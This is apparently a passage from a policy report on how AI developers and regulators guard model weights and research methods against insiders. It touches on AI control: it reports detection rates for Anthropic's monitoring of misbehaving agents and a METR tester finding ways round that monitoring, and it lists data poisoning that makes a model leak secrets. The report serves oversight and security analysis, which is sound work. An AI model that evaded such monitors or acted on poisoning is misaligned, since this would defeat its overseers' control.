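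In the company's tests, the first stage caught 91 per cent of 187 artificial examples of subtle attacks and missed about 17. It did better on two smaller sets from outside groups, catching all 37 examples in one and 98 per cent of 46 in the other. These results do not cover the later stage, which filters out supposed false alarms and could also discard a genuine attack.

A staff member from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, then spent three weeks in February and March 2026 looking for ways round the monitoring and found several new weaknesses, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic has fixed some of them.

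These tests concern misbehaving agents, so they provide little evidence about whether an engineer could steal a model's weights. But they do show that a company can publish a detection rate and a sample size without helping attackers get past its defences. It could do the same for weight theft by reporting, for instance, how many of 20 simulated thefts its staff stopped and how long each took to detect.

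Anthropic says that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, has been able to request an external review of the Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Whether a review examines access to weights will depend on what the trust requests. On 6 October 2026, Anthropic marked a goal of "world-class internal red-teaming" as complete, but its *Previous goals* shows that the goal was to test safeguards against misuse of the models, not against insiders stealing them.

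### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets several new laws on frontier AI. Its stated goal is to protect critical assets, including weights, from unauthorised access, disclosure or compromise. The controls resemble Anthropic's:

- encryption of stored and moving weights, with approval by several people and detailed logs
- interfaces that only authorised staff can use, with limits on the rate of use and regular reviews of who has access
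- screening and training for employees and contractors
- monitoring for unusual behaviour
- isolated environments for running models, with outgoing connections restricted by default

OpenAI leaves out much of what an outsider would need to judge its controls. It does not say which actions need several approvals or how many people can reach the weights. Nor does it say that insiders with access are excluded from the threats it defends against, which could mean that it defends against them or that it has not addressed the question. Some of the wording is noncommittal, such as the statement that OpenAI "may" monitor and log the granting of access to interfaces.

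OpenAI cites internal and external assessments, simulated attacks, and two standard certificates, SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001, as evidence. In a SOC 2 Type II audit, an outside firm checks whether a company's chosen controls operated over a period. ISO 27001 certifies that a company manages information security systematically. Both are useful, but a company could hold them and still have hundreds of employees who can copy a model.

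Press reports suggest that OpenAI has also restricted information to staff who need to know it. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that employees working on a sensitive model could discuss it in shared offices only with colleagues admitted to the project. In August 2026, OpenAI tightened its requirements for internal work on Astra, which it had not yet released. Rules about who may work with a model reduce the opportunities for misuse, but they do not necessarily reduce the number of administrators who can access its files.

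### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind bases its goals on RAND's scale, which makes them easier to compare with RAND's benchmarks than the other companies' goals. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended SL2 for models that could give significant help with cyberattacks or with weapons of mass destruction. It recommended SL3 for a model that had substantially accelerated AI research, and SL4 for one that could fully automate the work of a team of AI researchers. The company presented these as minimum levels for the whole field, but recommending them does not mean that it has reached them itself.

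Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* bases its requirements on how dangerous a model would be without safeguards. If releasing a model could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, Meta rates it "high" and introduces "heightened access controls to model weights" to prevent tampering and theft. The framework uses the same phrase for "critical" models, which could be dangerous even during development. For this more dangerous category, Meta promises to prevent theft only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable". However, Meta says it will continue to develop such a model only if the risks are within acceptable levels.

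Meta also challenges the premise that most staff can work without the weights. It argues that strictly limiting access is "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because more of the team needs to interact with the model. This is a fair objection for a company whose tools require every researcher to have the weights file. But Meta's framework does not discuss restricted interfaces like those RAND proposed. If such interfaces cannot support Meta's work, narrowing access will hinder development much more than the invented company's example suggests.

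Meta promises to publish an overview of its weight security, including its defences against internal threats, in the report that accompanies each frontier release. It may withhold details to protect trade secrets.

| Developer | Stated goal | Described control | Evidence in these documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Stop most non-state attackers, and insiders without access | Two-party approval, egress limits, fewer accounts with standing access | Audits and certificates without detailed findings; test results for monitoring of AI agents |
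| OpenAI | Prevent unauthorised access, disclosure or compromise | Approval by several people, rate-limited interfaces, screening, restricted egress | Audits and certificates without detailed findings |
| Google DeepMind | A RAND level for each dangerous ability | Little detail on staff access | None on staff access |
| Meta | Prevent tampering and theft | "Heightened access controls", not specified | A promised overview with each release |

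### What level have they reached?

In May 2025, Lisa Thiergart, who later led the drafting of the SL5 Standard, estimated that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3. SL3 is the first level on RAND's scale designed to withstand insiders, so by her estimate most had not fully reached it. This was one expert's judgement, made in the month Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 controls, so it may understate the companies' current security.

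Anthropic's later statements show roughly how it compares with RAND's SL3. It says that it can protect its weights from most criminal groups, which is part of what SL3 requires. The claim excludes employees who have access to the weights or can request it, so Anthropic concedes that it does not meet the rest. RAND's SL3 benchmark also allows at most 20 people to copy weights, and Anthropic has not published a comparable figure. ASL-3 is Anthropic's own standard and is not equivalent to SL3, despite the similar name.

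The public documents do not support even a rough estimate for the other three. An outside assessor would need to see the access lists, count the indirect routes to the weights, and try to get a copy out.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for each model and its physical infrastructure. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. OpenAI uses its governance framework as the public summary of how it follows the code. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025. A company that does not sign must still meet the Act's requirement by other means.

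The code is the most specific of the current rules on internal access. Signatories must set a security goal that covers insiders as well as outside attackers. For unreleased weights, the listed measures include:

- a register of every device and location that stores the weights
- encryption, and monitoring of access
- permission only for the people and software that need it, with a review at least every six months
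- interfaces hardened against theft, for example by limiting their output
- "limiting the number of people" who can reach the weights without such an interface
- background checks on staff who have access or might reasonably obtain it

The background checks in the last measure also cover people who could get into the systems that manage access. This includes administrators who would not appear on a simple list of people authorised to read the weights. Weights count as unreleased here if the company has not published them, even if customers use the model every day.

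The code calls for limiting the number of people with access to the weights but sets no number. A company that cut that group from 600 to 500 could claim to have followed the measure, although RAND's benchmark would allow at most 50 people to work directly with the weights on an isolated network. Signatories may also replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. That flexibility is sensible while the technology is changing, but it makes compliance harder for outsiders to judge. The code also calls for independent security reviews where appropriate, which leaves companies considerable room to decide when a review is appropriate.

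The European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on these models in August 2026, and in the same month it asked developers for information about their security. Their answers could be better evidence than what they publish voluntarily, because the Commission can fine a company for a false or misleading answer. Confidentiality rules may keep the details from the public.

### California and New York

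California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train very large models. Each must publish a framework describing, among other things, how it secures unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This wording covers both hostile employees and sabotage.

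The law requires each company to describe its own practices and follow them, with penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, but it doesn't specify any particular control. A promise is enforceable only to the extent that someone can tell when the company has broken it. If a company writes that two people must approve every copy of the weights, a single unapproved copy is a violation, but almost nothing would violate a promise to maintain appropriate access controls. The law may therefore encourage companies to describe their controls less precisely.

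SB 53 requires a company to explain how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them, but does not require an independent audit. It protects certain employees who report violations, so one of them could reveal that a promised control does not exist. OpenAI's framework also serves as its filing under this law. OpenAI reviews the framework at least once a year and publishes material changes within 30 days.

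The law requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. If an employee sold a model to a foreign government, the developer might not have to report it under that provision. Under the EU's stricter code, signatories should report a serious security breach, including the removal of weights, within five days of learning about it.

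New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's SB 53 in requiring large developers to publish a framework and keep to it, but it shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. Neither law limits how many people can access the weights or requires an outside expert to count them. A developer could comply with both laws even if 600 of its employees could each, acting alone, copy its newest model, as long as its published framework did not promise otherwise.

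## What does restricting access cost, and which risks remain?

A developer might leave 600 people with access to its weights partly because legal requirements are weak, but also because restrictions slow people's work. Meta has said that strict limits are incompatible with active development. When a restriction delays urgent work, staff look for a way round it, and each workaround can return people to the high-access group. Even a company that keeps this group small still has to protect its research methods, which it can't confine to one place.

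### Slower research and repairs

Restricting access slows work most when each step depends on the result of the last. Suppose a researcher needs 20 successive experiments to trace a fault in a model. At five minutes each, she finishes in under two hours. The draft SL5 Standard bans interactive coding in a Weight Enclave, where every new program has to be tested and signed before it runs. If that takes two hours each time, the 20 experiments take about 40 hours, or a working week. If it takes a working day, they take about four weeks.

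A researcher can save time by submitting several programs at once if she can list the likely explanations for a model's fault in advance. Interpretability researchers often can't, because they don't yet know what they are looking for. She could also experiment on a smaller model outside the enclave, but it may not have the same fault.

Delays are also expensive when they leave machines idle. If a training run crashes on machines that cost $20,000 an hour, a four-hour wait for a signed repair costs $80,000. An engineer with her old permissions might have fixed the fault in ten minutes, so her manager will be tempted to restore those permissions.

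Screening can also delay the use of outside data. Under the draft, a person has to review data that the automatic screening flags as possibly malicious, although a company may check only a sample. If the screening wrongly flags 1 per cent of a million documents, it sends reviewers 10,000 harmless ones.

Training across several sites may become impossible, because large transfers between enclaves have to travel on physical media. If the machines in an ordinary run exchanged updates every ten seconds, a daily delivery would replace 8,640 exchanges with one. The company would need a different training method or a building large enough to hold all the machines. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether several encryption devices in a row could protect a long-distance link from a capable state. If they could, the rule requiring physical media might be relaxed.

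### A few custodians and closely watched staff

Operations on weights need a SenL-5 custodian's approval, and keeping one on duty for all 168 hours of a week takes at least five people working 40 hours each. A company with six custodians can barely cover this. If two resign, requests will wait, or tired custodians will approve them without looking closely. Training more custodians solves this problem but enlarges the group the company wanted to keep small.

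Custodians also work in unusual conditions. The draft's Red Zones have no windows unless safety codes require them, and staff enter through a small chamber between two interlocking doors. They can't use wireless devices inside. They must re-sign their access agreements at least once a year, and the company may suspend their access if monitoring raises a concern.

Some good engineers will refuse to work under strict access limits and monitoring. Those who accept may become reluctant to admit to a debt or a suspicious contact, because they could lose their access. Strict monitoring may therefore discourage the early reports that would help the company most.

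Staff turnover adds to the difficulty. If ten of the 30 people with high access leave and are replaced each year, after five years there will be 50 people who used to have that access. Closing their accounts stops them from copying the weights, but they still know the company's defences.

### How the high-access group grows back

Suppose the invented company grants two exceptions a month, each for a job that takes a fortnight. If nobody withdraws them, the high-access group grows from 30 people to 54 in a year and 102 in three years. At the earlier rate of 0.1 per cent per person, the yearly chance of at least one hostile insider rises from 3 per cent to about 10 per cent after three years. If every exception expires after a month, about two are open at any time and the group stays at around 32.

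Unneeded permissions seem to be common in ordinary businesses. TechRadar's *Insider risk on the rise* reports a survey by the software vendor CloudEagle, which found that half of employees had more access to important applications than they needed, and that 48 per cent of former staff kept their login details for some applications months after leaving. CloudEagle has an interest in making the problem look large, and these applications are not systems that hold weights, so the figures are only a rough indication.

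The number of privileged users at the National Security Agency also grew after the agency tried to cut it. People who lose a permission still have to do the work that required it, so many of the users who reapplied may have had good reasons.

Shared accounts are harder to notice because they don't make the access list longer. If four researchers borrow a colleague's login to skip the queue, the list shows one name for five people, and the logs can't show which of them copied a file. Someone who can use both an engineer's account and an approver's can approve her own request. Forbidding account sharing may not be enough. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeat a figure from RAND's 2024 study that 57 per cent of employees write passwords on sticky notes.

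Giving permissions an expiry date removes forgotten ones, as long as renewal isn't automatic. A manager who receives 50 renewal requests at once will probably approve them all. Renewal is safer if each request requires a current task and the permission lapses when the manager doesn't answer.

Setting permissions to expire does not end access through shared logins or new indirect routes to the weights, so the company also needs to recount regularly how many people have access. At two exceptions a month, 12 unneeded permissions could build up between the six-monthly reviews in the EU's code of practice. The recount should cover every route to a copy, because the official list does not show who is using a shared login.

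A recount can also show where the company needs a better tool. If eight researchers keep asking for the same exception, an interface built for that one task could remove their need for direct access. Without it, the company will have to keep refusing a reasonable request.

### Why methods escape when weights do not

*Algorithmic insights* are the techniques and design knowledge that make AI models better or cheaper. They include new model designs, better ways to train a finished model for a particular purpose, and methods for making models run faster. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved, about every eight months, the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance.

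Some of the most valuable insights are very small. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of the attention mechanism in the *transformer*, the design behind most current language models. Experts at their workshop said such an idea could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

An egress limit of 100 gigabytes a year would make stealing a 2-terabyte model take 20 years, but it would still let out more than 30 million pages of text a year, at about 3 kilobytes a page. A complete training system with 50,000 lines of code might take up only 2 megabytes, which is small enough to email.

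An insight can also leak without passing over the network. An employee can remember it, or a visitor can read it from a whiteboard. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention two ways of picking up speech, which would be no use for stealing terabytes of data: a directional microphone with a range of 150 metres, and a technique from a 2014 experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that recovered speech from a silent video of a vibrating crisp packet.

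The argument for restricting access to weights rests on the assumption that most staff don't need to read them. The invented company's 800 researchers can work without the weights file, but they do need insights into how the company trains its models. The company can't restrict access to those insights nearly as tightly, so it has to divide them among staff.

### RAND's study of algorithmic insights

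In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND published a study of how to protect insights. They extended RAND's 2024 framework for weights with help from 20 experts. Ten attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the others contributed remotely. Participants judged which attacks were feasible for five classes of attacker and how well different defences would work. The team then compared the two sets of scores to find defences that were too weak or stricter than necessary. It also interviewed eight experts and searched published work.

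Four of the panel's participants specialised in security engineering, four in security leadership and three in human spying, but only one in AI research and one in AI safety. The panel was therefore better placed to judge how spies might steal an insight than how much the defences would slow research. The study's statements about productivity are expert opinion, not measurements.

The team identified 44 ways to steal insights, in nine categories such as stolen credentials, human spying and attacks through suppliers. It took 38 of them from the 2024 study of weights. The other six are:

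- former employees who take their knowledge with them
- conversations that lead employees to reveal more than they realise
- surveillance from outside the building
- recording devices hidden inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- tampering with training data so that a model later leaks secrets

The experts worried most about people, including loyal employees who say too much at a conference. They thought even amateurs could exploit former employees, exposed passwords and badly configured systems. AI coding assistants are another concern, because an assistant that can read all of a company's code may suggest one team's secret technique to a programmer on another team.

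Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five Insight Security Levels (ISL1 to ISL5), aimed at the same five classes of attacker as RAND's levels for weights. They call compartments the central principle of protecting insights. Because a company can't gather its insights in one place, it has to limit how much each person and system holds.

### One question at five levels

An appendix to the study illustrates the levels with a fictional company, FrontierOrg. One of its teams has found a cheaper way to train models. Dr Chen, who works on another team, needs to know how this training recipe depends on the mix of data. If the company takes no precautions, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read.

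| Level | How FrontierOrg separates its teams | How Chen gets an answer | What her stolen account would expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | It secures logins and messages but has no compartments | She reads the full recipe herself | The recipe and other teams' methods |
| ISL2 | Managers share research only with those who need it | The other team's leader sends a summary | Her own team's work and the summary |
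| ISL3 | Access systems enforce compartments with code names | A member of the other team writes a summary without the secret details, and the system logs the transfer | The same, but unusual requests set off an alert |
| ISL4 | Each compartment has its own encryption keys | Two people approve the summary, which carries a marker unique to her | The same, but investigators can trace a leaked copy |
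| ISL5 | Compartments have separate buildings, staff and suppliers | Two researchers write the summary, a security officer checks it, and staff carry it over by hand | The same, with no digital route to other compartments |

Moving to ISL2 reduces what her account exposes more than any other step, and it mostly requires managers to stop sharing everything with everyone. The higher levels make the boundary harder to bypass, which matters because a determined spy won't respect an informal custom. The appendix is a thought experiment, so it doesn't show how well any of these boundaries would work in practice.

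It also leaves out what Chen might lose by seeing only a summary. The summary answers her question, but the full recipe might have shown her that she was collecting the wrong data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that it is especially difficult to confine AI researchers to one compartment, because they often need to combine ideas from several areas. Someone also has to put the pieces together for each training run, and that person will know far more than one compartment's secrets.

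### Why protecting insights disrupts more of the working day

A company can guard weights mainly through rules about machines, and the strictest rules affect only the few people who work on those machines. Insights are also in people's heads, so protecting them means restricting what people say, where they work and whom they meet. These restrictions have to cover everyone who knows something valuable.

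At ISL3, researchers can't use personal devices for their work, and software limits copying and screenshots. At ISL4, they can work remotely only from approved locations. They also have to report certain relationships, submit publications for review and be searched when they leave a secure area. ISL5 bans remote work on the protected insights, restricts travel and may require staff to live on site.

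The experts disagreed about whether such measures were worthwhile, but they largely agreed on the facts. Neither side denied that strong security would be costly or that the threat was real.

A company can protect its weights and its insights at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that one might reasonably protect weights at level 4 and insights at ISL2. At the invented company, the 30 people with high access would work under strict rules, while the 800 researchers would follow need-to-know sharing and ordinary good practice. That seems a sensible compromise if the company mainly fears misuse of a finished model, but it would leave the company's methods exposed to a capable foreign intelligence service.

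### Would thieves simply steal methods instead?

One objection to guarding weights is that it only redirects thieves. A spy who can't reach the 30 people with access to the weights can try to recruit one of the 800 researchers and ask how the company trains its models.

Stealing the training method is less immediately useful than stealing the weights, which can be run at once, because the thief still needs data, engineers, computing power and time to train a model. If training efficiency triples each year, a rival whose methods were a year out of date would need about $234 million to match a model that cost $78 million to train, as GPT-4 reportedly did. Stealing the full year's advances would save the rival $156 million, but it would still have to spend the other $78 million, and a single stolen insight would save much less.

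Developers with good methods still need hardware, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek shows. It reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, a figure that excludes earlier research and experiments. Analysts have estimated its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

This reply applies best to criminals and terrorists, who usually can't train a frontier model. But a small group could cheaply apply some stolen techniques to a model whose weights are already public. A group that can't use an insight could also sell it to someone who can.

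The reply is much weaker when the thief is a state or company with its own data centres, because a method may be worth more to it than a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to improve the model. A rival that stole this technique before it was published could have improved every language model it trained afterwards. Some insights lose their value quickly, though, because other researchers discover them independently or find something better.

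Another problem with the objection is that methods attract thieves even without tighter control of weights. Linwei Ding took Google's designs and software secrets, and the charges against him did not involve the company's weights. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the methods used to produce them, so restricting access to the weights protects those methods too.

Guarding weights therefore remains worthwhile even if some thieves switch targets. If the danger is misuse, most of the benefit comes from keeping a finished model away from people who could not build one. Guarding weights does less to preserve a company's lead over a well-equipped rival. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues did not try to estimate the damage from stealing particular insights, so their study can't show how much of the benefit would be lost.

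### Does secrecy make a company harder to scrutinise?

Restrictions on weights can obstruct safety research, because researchers sometimes need to look inside a model to understand why it behaves dangerously. At the invented company, 32 of the 40 interpretability researchers have to work through interfaces, and outside researchers may get even less access.

Staff and outside evaluators can still do much of this work through vetted functions and servers with capped output. They mainly lose speed and the freedom to follow an unexpected result. They also depend on the developer to keep the interface working and to approve their access. The developer could refuse an awkward test and cite security, so evaluators need an agreement that lets them appeal to someone other than the team they are examining.

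Secrecy about insights threatens dissent more than restricting access to weights does. An employee who knows only her own part of a project may not realise that the whole is dangerous. At ISL4, the company reviews what staff publish and sets rules for their use of social media. It may also plant false information and mark each copy of a document to identify leakers. These methods would expose an employee who warned a regulator as easily as one who sold secrets.

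Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include a way to report wrongdoing, with protection for those who use it, from ISL2 upwards. That protection will do little to help if the managers who run a compartment also decide which complaints may leave it. Staff need to be able to report to someone outside the compartment who is allowed to hear the secret details.

Guarding weights does not itself require this much secrecy. A company can stop nearly everyone from copying a model and still tell all its staff that the model exists, what it did in safety tests and which safeguards failed. Most internal critics need the test results rather than the weights. If the results would reveal a valuable method, the company could let a few safety reviewers see the information in every compartment. Those reviewers would know more than almost anyone else, so spies would have a strong reason to recruit them.
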